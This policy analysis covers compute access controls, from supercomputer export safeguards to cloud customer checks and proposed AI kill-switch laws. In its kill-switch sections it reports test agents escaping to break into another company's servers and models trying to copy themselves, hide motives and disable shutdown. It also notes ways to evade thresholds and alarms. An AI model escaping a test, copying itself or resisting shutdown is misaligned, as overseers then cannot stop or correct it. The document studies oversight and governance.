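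Just Security proposes adapting this to AI companies, with stricter checks for more dangerous access. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, including questions about their finances and continued checks after hiring. The company would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the responses, so restrictions would depend on conduct as well.

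In the example of 1,000 developers, where foreigners are three times as likely to misuse access, the company can expect 1.8 misusers. Suppose that vetting everyone, including citizens, would catch half of the misusers and wrongly reject 2% of the honest developers. The company would remove 0.9 of the expected 1.8 misusers and lose about 20 honest developers. Excluding all foreigners would remove 1.2 misusers but lose about 399 honest developers. Vetting looks much better on these numbers, but the accuracy figures are guesses, and a check that caught only one misuser in ten would achieve little.

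The results of individual vetting also depend partly on nationality, because a Chinese researcher is likely to have parents in China, visit them and keep in touch with old colleagues, all of which can count as substantive contacts. Just Security concedes that some of the law still depends directly on nationality. Exemptions that let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries don't cover Chinese citizens. A company may need a separate licence for each Chinese employee who works with controlled material, and must keep that employee away from the material while the application is pending. The policy is to refuse licences for technology on the military list.

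Checking staff for foreign influence also conflicts with employment law. Many leading AI companies are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry and let the person request the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but a researcher whom an agency mistook for someone else would find it very hard to correct the error.

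Checks on foreign ties also target only one kind of insider. Tian's dispute with another intern began after ByteDance hired him. Checks during employment might reveal debts or new contacts abroad, but they would probably miss a quarrel like that. A company that vets its staff therefore still needs to limit and record what approved staff do.

Government help with vetting could also give officials influence over whom a private company employs. Companies can refuse the help for now, but if clearance became a condition of working on the best models, an administration in a dispute with a company could delay or withdraw clearances for that company's engineers without having to publish its reasons.

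## Checking who uses a machine and for what purpose

Governments have also limited computers to approved users and approved work, with somebody checking that the limits are followed. American officials were already imposing such rules on supercomputers sold abroad while they were still arguing with universities over campus supercomputers. A buyer in a country that worried them had to sign a safeguard plan, a list of security conditions that came with the machine.

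### A safeguard plan, from licence to inspection

The United States and Japan negotiated the first such plan in 1984, according to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. An American company that wanted to sell a fast computer to India or China, for example, applied to the Commerce Department for a licence. Several agencies reviewed the application, and the department's export control office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told the company which conditions the buyer had to accept. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard version from the late 2000s, which works roughly as follows:

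1. The buyer states what the computer is for and promises to use it for nothing else. Work on nuclear explosives, on missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and on chemical or biological weapons plants is forbidden.
2. The buyer keeps the computer in a secure building. Reselling it, or adding hardware that makes it faster, requires American permission.
3. Security staff at the site decide whether each user is acceptable and supervise the creation of accounts. They change passwords often, at unpredictable times, and refuse a password to anyone who breaks the conditions.
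4. Software on the machine admits only authorised users, limits how much they can use and logs what they do. It also has to protect its own accounting records, which Allan Scherr had been able to reset at MIT.
5. The site monitors security round the clock. Staff inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that don't conform to the licence.
6. Staff check the logs against the approved uses, keep them for at least two years and report any suspected breach to the exporter immediately.
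7. American officials may inspect the site at short notice. They can analyse the programs, read the logs and check that every user is acceptable.

The plan bans remote use unless BIS authorises it. The ban covers "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Someone who only enters data into an approved program, such as a bank's transaction system, doesn't have computational access. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* says that if remote users could run their own programs, each of their sites might need a signed addendum. In BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, filled in for a fictional weather forecaster, one person signs for the company and all its remote users.

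The plan also barred nationals of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the machine without American permission. Commercial buyers, however, only had to stop these nationals from programming it.

In most of these steps, the buyer's own staff do the checking. That works well when an honest buyer has a dishonest user. If the buyer itself wants to design missiles, the safeguards depend entirely on the inspections. Universities and military buyers usually also needed their own government to certify the plan, but that government might itself have wanted the missiles.

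### India's weather computer

India's weather service used a Cray supercomputer to track monsoons. In May 1992 Indian newspapers reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to use it for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but had been turned away. The newspapers called the refusal American highhandedness. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray's officials cited the refusal as evidence that the safeguards worked.

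The incident is good evidence that somebody enforced the conditions against people who asked openly. Refusing the engineers required no investigation, because they had explained what they wanted. Catching a meteorologist who ran a missile calculation among his own jobs would have been much harder.

Cray had by then built a second machine, a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. The Indian government had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though much less powerful than Cray's best machines. It sold for about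 $350,000, and two Russian research institutes were among the 14 buyers.

Cray complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a project against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Both may be right. The dispute denied the institute a Cray for years, but a safeguard plan binds only buyers who want the machine enough to accept its terms. India could use its own machine, the Param, in its nuclear programme without asking permission or letting Americans read its logs.

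### The American who read China's logs

IBM sent Zaphiris Christidis to Beijing to tune its supercomputers for China's weather service. He later told The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, that an export licence for one of them required a US citizen to check its logs, and that he took on this role.

Whenever a program ran, the machine recorded the program's name, running time and other details. Every three months Christidis sorted these records by user and application and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Officials from the American embassy and the Defense Department sometimes visited to ask what he thought. He says he never saw anything remotely suspicious.

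Christidis was much better placed than a visiting inspector because he knew how weather models behave and had access to all the logs. An unfamiliar program that ran for days would probably have caught his attention. But names and running times don't prove what a program calculated, and, as he pointed out, nobody simulating a nuclear explosion would name the file after it. He also worked for the seller, which had an interest in his finding nothing.

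The Next Platform argues that China wouldn't have chosen an IBM machine for secret work, since it could build its own. If that is right, his clean reports are weak evidence that log checks deter misuse, because nobody was likely to misuse that machine anyway.

### Thresholds that went out of date

Safeguard plans came with export licences, so a computer too slow to need a licence usually had no plan. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. According to Johnston, the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because supercomputers were huge and few, and buyers needed the maker's help to run them. Then manufacturers learned to reach similar speeds with many ordinary processors in parallel, and the government kept raising its licensing thresholds.

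| When | Threshold in MTOPS | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Safeguards under the arrangement with Japan |
| 1993 | 2,000 | The new US definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 | A licence for military or weapons-related buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia |
| 1996 | 7,000 | A licence for civilian buyers in the same countries |
| By 2004 | 190,000 | Reports to BIS after licensed exports to those countries |

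The highest threshold in the table is almost a thousand times the lowest, but the thresholds had different purposes, so they give only a rough idea of the pace. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a common type in 1998, was rated at about 408 MTOPS, which would have been fast enough to require safeguards at the start of the decade. The ratings of five such computers added up to about 2,000 MTOPS.

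A rule based on a technical feature can also miss machines that do the same job without it. Christidis said that IBM's and Cray's custom-built networks brought their machines under export restrictions, while a cluster joined with standard networking equipment might not have been covered. People at Cray told The Next Platform that this had been true a few years earlier but was changing. Christidis remembered the speed limit as 2 MTOPS, a thousandth of the official figure, so he may be less reliable on the regulations than on his own routine.

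The 1996 thresholds relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found no empirical evidence behind that conclusion. The study contained no calculation to support its claim that controlling slower machines cost too much. The departments had also asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use the computers for military work, but the study did not include one because the US government had not collected the data. Officials also could not explain why they had set one threshold at 2,000 MTOPS if everything below 4,000 could not be controlled.

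The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially difficult in China. From January 1996 to September 1997, they sold 77 fast computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

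The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was a relic of the Cold War and that computing power was secondary for many military uses. When GAO asked for the research behind this claim, Commerce again referred it to the Stanford study. A second GAO report from the same day, also called *Export Controls* (1998), describes an Energy Department study that partly supports Commerce. The study found that a country building its first simple nuclear weapons needed only personal computers. But India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests of May 1998, because they now had test data. China stood to gain most, particularly if a treaty banned testing.

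GAO was right that officials had not shown the computers to be uncontrollable. It found few foreign suppliers, and agencies gave it no evidence that buyers had secretly upgraded American machines past the thresholds. The Stanford study had poor evidence for its dates, but the speed of an ordinary Pentium II suggests it was right that the computers were becoming harder to control, since no licensing office could keep track of every group of five desktop computers.

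### Inspections that checked the wrong thing

The checks on machines that did need a licence were also weak. American officials visited computers after delivery, but GAO found that they confirmed only that the machine was where it was supposed to be. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was used, and the visiting officials had no special training. Experts could have found out how a machine was used by going through its internal data, but this would have been expensive and intrusive.

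Some governments didn't allow the visits. China refused them until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to accept them. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington. When GAO's own staff asked to see three sites in Beijing, the Chinese government refused access to one of them.

The stricter conditions in the safeguard plans went largely unused. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring the exporter's job. In Beijing, IBM assigned someone who understood the work to do the monitoring, but a company under less pressure from its licence might not have paid for such a person.

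### Customer checks in the cloud

A cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, keeps the machines in its own data centres, so it can do much of what a foreign buyer's staff had to do under a safeguard plan. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check their largest customers, much as banks must establish who their clients are.

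Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold high enough to spare most customers and revise it as technology changed. For customers above the threshold, a provider would verify who was behind the account, keep records and report those who were high-risk. Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than restricting chip sales. A provider can reduce a customer's computing power or suspend the account at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once sold.

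None of this requires reading the customer's files. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100-class chips in one building for 30 days. Besides the chip counts and running times that any data centre operator can see, the provider knows who is paying and whether a fast network joins the chips. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

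A steady load on all the chips for weeks suggests training, whereas demand for a finished model usually rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it combines training with running the model. The provider can reasonably conclude from the load that a customer is training a large model, but can't tell whether the model will design medicines or attack software.

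Providers could also ask customers for more information as they rent more computing power. A customer renting eight chips might need only a verified identity and a payment card. One renting several hundred might have to disclose its owners and the purpose of the work, and one renting thousands might have to name its users, prove that it has good security and accept audits. A company could grade access to a dangerous model in the same way, for instance by letting only vetted defenders use the model's full hacking abilities and monitoring how they use them.

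Large, established organisations will pass such checks most easily. A volunteer who maintains software used by thousands of hospitals may need the same model just as much, but has no security department to fill in the forms. Unless the provider helps such volunteers qualify, basing access on trust can leave important software undefended while criminals find other tools.

### American rules on rented chips

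For several years US export rules restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but apparently not renting chips to them. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover computing services, because a provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there supplied computing to China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a May 2025 warning from BIS that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies would be a red flag for possible military use.

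The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control law to computing that foreign adversaries access through the cloud. BIS argued for the bill, but Congress had not passed it when BIS issued a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of that rule.

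The BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from using data centres elsewhere to get round chip controls, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Suppliers need a licence above a limit equivalent to about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes.

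Like a safeguard plan, the rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts providing that much computing to a restricted company, its operator needs a licence. Suppliers also have to find out who owns the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a permitted customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company. The main exemption is for systems used only to recommend products or content.

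Operators that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so they have until mid-February 2027. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals. This reading will probably surprise many companies, according to the National Law Review article.

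According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia had already told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese company, more than six times the new rule's limit.

The limit still allows substantial training. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, so a company just below the limit could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 13 months. BIS counts processing power instead of chips, so newer hardware doesn't automatically loosen the limit, but more efficient training methods will.

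Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access, into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill. A version of the Act that circulated in November would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Cloud Security Act, a separate and milder bill from June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

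### Compute thresholds in AI safety laws

Laws on AI safety use training compute for a different purpose, to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The customer with 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in a month. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

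California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. California counts both the original training and fine-tuning toward this threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

None of these laws caps the compute a developer may use or makes it ask permission before a training run. They also put the duty on the developer instead of the company that rents out the chips, so they cover a developer that owns its cluster. But a regulator has to rely largely on that developer's own count of the compute it used.

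### Privacy and divided orders

Identity checks reveal less than a safeguard plan that lets inspectors read a user's programs. But billing records show when a company starts a large project and how big it is. A journalist or dissident may also have good reason to rent a computer anonymously. A high threshold for checks avoids most of the harm to individuals, since few rent hundreds of chips. Voluntary reporting could be harder on customers, who might never learn that a provider had reported them and so couldn't correct a mistake.

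A customer can also stay below a threshold by dividing its order, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers to get 7,000 in total. The November rule counts linked data centres together, and Katten explains that this includes sites that share resources, balance work between them or copy data as a unified whole. A single training run across all ten sites might make them count as linked, but each operator would see only its own part. The customer would lose some efficiency by training at separate sites, though probably less than the evader in Rahman's simulation, whose sites each had at most 16 H100s.

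A government could detect this with a central register of large contracts. The register would attract spies, so regulators would have to log every search and limit who could make one.

### Companies that own their machines

Identity checks at a cloud provider don't affect a company that trains on its own cluster, and many of the largest developers have one. The safeguard plans show that this problem can be solved. They applied to buyers who owned their supercomputers, and the government could require them because it could refuse to license the sale. It could attach similar conditions to exported AI chips, and the November rule partly does so by making foreign owners responsible for later changes in use.

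An American company doesn't need an export licence to buy chips in the United States, so the government would need another law to impose conditions on their use. The state safety laws require large developers to explain how they manage risks, but don't provide for inspectors to read their logs.

### Stolen accounts

Checking a customer's identity doesn't help when a thief uses that customer's account. In 2026 Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant described break-ins in which criminals ran AI models at their victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day and some bills reached $1 million before the criminals lost access.

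Much of this access is resold. A service called Jet Night offers what it describes as unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers infer that it can profit only by using stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. One supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

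That is about $2,000 a minute, so a spending cap of $10,000 a day would have stopped the thief in about five minutes. The usage limits in the old safeguard plans would still be useful, provided that someone with a stolen key can't raise them. In one case, an intruder used a flaw in software that routes requests to models to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

Alerts triggered only by heavy use can come too late. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alarms. In several other cases, intruders turned on AI services that the victim had switched off. A company that doesn't use AI models could treat any attempt to enable them as an emergency, however little computing it involves.

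These criminals mostly stole answers from finished models. Training a large model with stolen access would be harder to hide, because it needs thousands of chips for weeks and somebody would normally notice the bill. But a person who wants a few harmful answers could buy them from a reseller and never appear in any provider's records.

### What carries over from the supercomputers

The clearest lesson from the supercomputer period is that a machine's location is weak evidence of its use. The Chip Security Act, which Eastland says Congress may also add to the defence package, would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips. Nvidia has announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors. Like the visits in the 1990s, these measures could expose smuggling. But a chip can sit in an approved building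 in Malaysia while a forbidden customer uses it from Shanghai, so the government would also need the customer records.

Regulators should also expect thresholds to go out of date. In the 1990s the US government raised its limits because ordinary machines had reached them. Regulators may instead have to lower limits meant to prevent a fixed dangerous capability, because better methods keep reducing the compute it requires. Officials need to record why they chose a number so that their successors know when to change it.

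A cloud provider has a large advantage over the inspectors of that period, because it controls the machine and can see usage as it happens, without needing a foreign government's permission to visit. But it has a conflict of interest like IBM's in Beijing, because it may lose a big customer's business by reporting them. An outside auditor could reduce that problem by checking a sample of the provider's records.

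Assigning one expert to each machine would be much harder now. GAO counted 220 fast computers exported to about 50 countries of concern between January 1996 and September 1997. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped. Software would have to do most of the monitoring and refer unusual cases to people.

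A weather centre's workload was also narrow enough for Christidis to know what normal use looked like. AI training programs resemble each other whatever the model is for. Unlike a weather program, which produces a forecast, a training run produces a model that people can later use for purposes nobody declared. A provider that approves a run for drug research would have to keep checking how people use the model after training, and by then the customer may be running it on another provider's chips.

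## Who should be able to cut off the compute

Limiting access to compute means giving someone the power to cut it off, and a cloud provider that can suspend a dangerous customer can just as easily suspend a harmless one. Shutdown power, often called a "kill switch", is the technical means and legal authority to slow or stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant in hazardous conditions.

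A refinery's engineers can decide in advance what pressure is too high and fit a sensor to measure it. AI has no agreed equivalent, so whoever can cut off the compute has to use judgement, often quickly and with poor information.

### Stopping a model, a cluster or the next job

To stop a model, a company ends all inference with one set of weights. The chips stay available for other work, and people who use other models notice nothing. But somebody has to find every copy, checkpoint and derived model. OpenAI missed a checkpoint when it first shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack.

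Stopping a cluster ends every job on it, so nobody has to work out which program is at fault. If a misbehaving agent uses 1,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips, stopping only the agent for a day loses 24,000 chip-hours, while stopping the whole cluster loses 2.4 million. Training runs can restart from their last checkpoint, but a hospital that relies on a model running on the cluster loses access to it immediately. Stopping one cluster also doesn't stop any copies of the agent running on others.

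Refusing future compute means turning down the next job, ending a contract or withholding new chips. It suits slower problems, such as a customer who keeps ignoring safety rules, but it is no use in an emergency because it doesn't interrupt anything already running. It is also easy to abuse quietly, because a provider can say its cluster is full and the customer may never learn whether that was true.

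None of these actions works well against a model that people have downloaded. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that shutting down a local machine remotely requires some way to access it, which its owner may disable. Disconnecting a user from a data centre is much simpler.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive to stop a dangerous system | Main risk of abuse |
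|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Minutes, once staff see the problem | Best, since it has the logs, code and weights | Weak if stopping loses sales or exposes a mistake | Keeping a dangerous system running for its own benefit |
| The compute provider | Minutes to disconnect a customer | Usually limited to chips, running times and traffic | Weak, since the customer is paying | Cutting off a competitor |
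| A government | Hours to weeks | Mostly what companies report | Strong after a disaster, less certain before one | Punishing a company that opposes it |
| Several parties jointly | As slow as the last approval needed | Potentially good, if they share information | Mixed | One party blocking the others, or all of them colluding |

Companies can usually act fastest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most AI labs already have ways to stop their systems but lawmakers might have to require them, according to Antena 3's *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*. OpenAI could have stopped its test at the first alert in June but chose not to.

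A provider could act as a check on the AI company if the two are separate. Mondaq says that outside data centres host nearly all AI systems. That may be true of the systems most business customers use, but many of the largest developers have their own clusters. When they use those clusters, no separate provider can act as a check. Providers can also know more about a model than their usage records show. Amazon's cloud service offered Anthropic's models, and Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the government's order in June.

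That order took effect immediately, so a government can act quickly once it has made a decision, but the controls then lasted 18 days.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on shutdown power in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office has published a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 13 July. The draft would give the main role to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency.

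The bill covers an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The $100 million test roughly matches $10^{26}$ operations at the rental prices that Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. If nobody changes the test, it will cover less over time because training a model with a given capability will cost less. The price of an operation falls by nearly half over two years. If the number of operations needed for that capability also falls threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train now will cost about $6 million in two years. If the number falls tenfold a year,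 the model will cost roughly $500,000.

The revenue test is ambiguous because it counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If the phrase means a particular model, the law would not cover a newly released model at first, perhaps during its most dangerous months, because it has no earlier revenue. If the phrase means all of a company's large models, the law would cover a new one immediately. The secretary could settle this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after.

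Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as reducing a system's compute, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include, with no minimum level of harm, a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

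If the secretary determines, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the department can order the company to slow or stop the system. The company must then preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Such verification might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed.

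Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. Even the smaller fine exceeds the roughly $1.4 million a day taken in by a company that makes $500 million a year from its system. But a company that makes $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay $20 million a day than to switch off its main product. For a company that size, the attorney general's power to sue for a court order probably matters more than the fine.

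### Testing the bill on real incidents

The kill switch bill doesn't clearly cover either the Hugging Face attack or the June order to Anthropic, though Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites both in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) and claims that the bill addresses the problems behind them.

Under the bill, a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own test of its models' hacking abilities. Lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the agents were still in the test.

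A bigger obstacle is that the model was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released the model involved in the breach. The secretary could extend the definition of a covered system to unreleased models. Under the July draft, though, the secretary could not update the definition of a covered incident, so the exemption for testing would remain. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count.

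The reporting deadline would not have stopped the attack either. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. Even if the 15 days had started with the first alert on 27 June, the report would not have been due until 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A report filed within 15 days can help officials learn from an incident, but they would need a much faster warning to intervene in an attack that spreads within hours.

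The sponsors seem to have written most of the bill before the incident became public, which explains some of the poor fit. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The incident still gave the sponsors a strong reason to introduce the bill, but the timing weakens the criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill might be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

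The worry in the June case was a jailbreak. Nobody had reported that the model killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, so the secretary would have had to read the definitions broadly to order a shutdown. A government with the same worry might therefore have turned to export law again.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, seems to fit the Hugging Face incident better. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could use this power before a model's release, but they would still need to know that the model existed and recognise the risk in time.

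### Who should decide

Lieu's office argues that no rule requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. It also says the government needs a clear legal power, because in June it had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop Anthropic's models. The office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. The poll is good evidence that a switch would be popular, but it doesn't show that voters want the government to control it.

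Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to control the kill switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). His bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a switch. On 16 September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study would cause delay.

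Kennedy's approach gives the decision to the people who know the system best. It works well when an honest company loses control of a model, but much less well when the company is the problem, because an executive who wanted to seize power with her company's AI would be unlikely to switch it off.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He thought the government was more likely to misuse the power or create new problems, and he expected companies to do the minimum that regulators required instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is convincing for an attack that unfolds in hours, but less so for a company that knows about a danger for weeks and keeps its model running.

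Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doesn't oppose a switch but thinks it isn't enough without other safeguards (Ali, 2026, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*). He thinks AI systems can't yet take over computers on their own and become impossible to stop, and he worries more about people using AI to do harm, according to Eastern Eye's *Bill Gates Issues Stark AI Warning*. His main remedy is to monitor advanced models and record what they do (Rai, 2026, *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'*).

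The Hugging Face incident mostly supports him. OpenAI's agents did take over other organisations' computers, but OpenAI could still shut down the models behind them. For weeks it had that ability but lacked an accurate picture of what the agents were doing. Future systems may be harder to stop. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. Those attempts are a long way from success, but a company should clearly keep the shutdown switch on machines that its agents can't reach.

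*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, Lawfare, 2026) discusses who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill names the homeland security secretary as the person who would use it and lists possible actions, from blocking one account to stopping a whole system. The bill is weak on when those actions would be justified, because its definition of an incident excludes some serious events and includes some trivial ones.

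### The bill's prospects

By 5 October at least nine other Democrats and two Republicans had joined Lieu in sponsoring the bill, according to PolicyRisk. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu said earlier that month that Congress could pass it in the session after the elections, Broadband Breakfast reported. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would have to be introduced again.

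Its chances in the House should improve then, because Lieu will become the fourth-ranking Democrat in a chamber his party controls. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump, who has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", could veto it, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

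### Abuse by the controller

A government that can shut down a company's product may be able to influence the company just by threatening to. In an editorial on Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) accused the department's head, Pete Hegseth, of trying to force the company to do work it had not agreed to. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* includes an argument that, by threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department told every American company to do business on the government's terms or lose its business. These are critics' readings of the dispute, but a shutdown power would increase the pressure they describe.

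The House bill has some protections against this. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must report it to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The court is the first decision-maker independent of the secretary, and the company could lose many customers before the judges rule.

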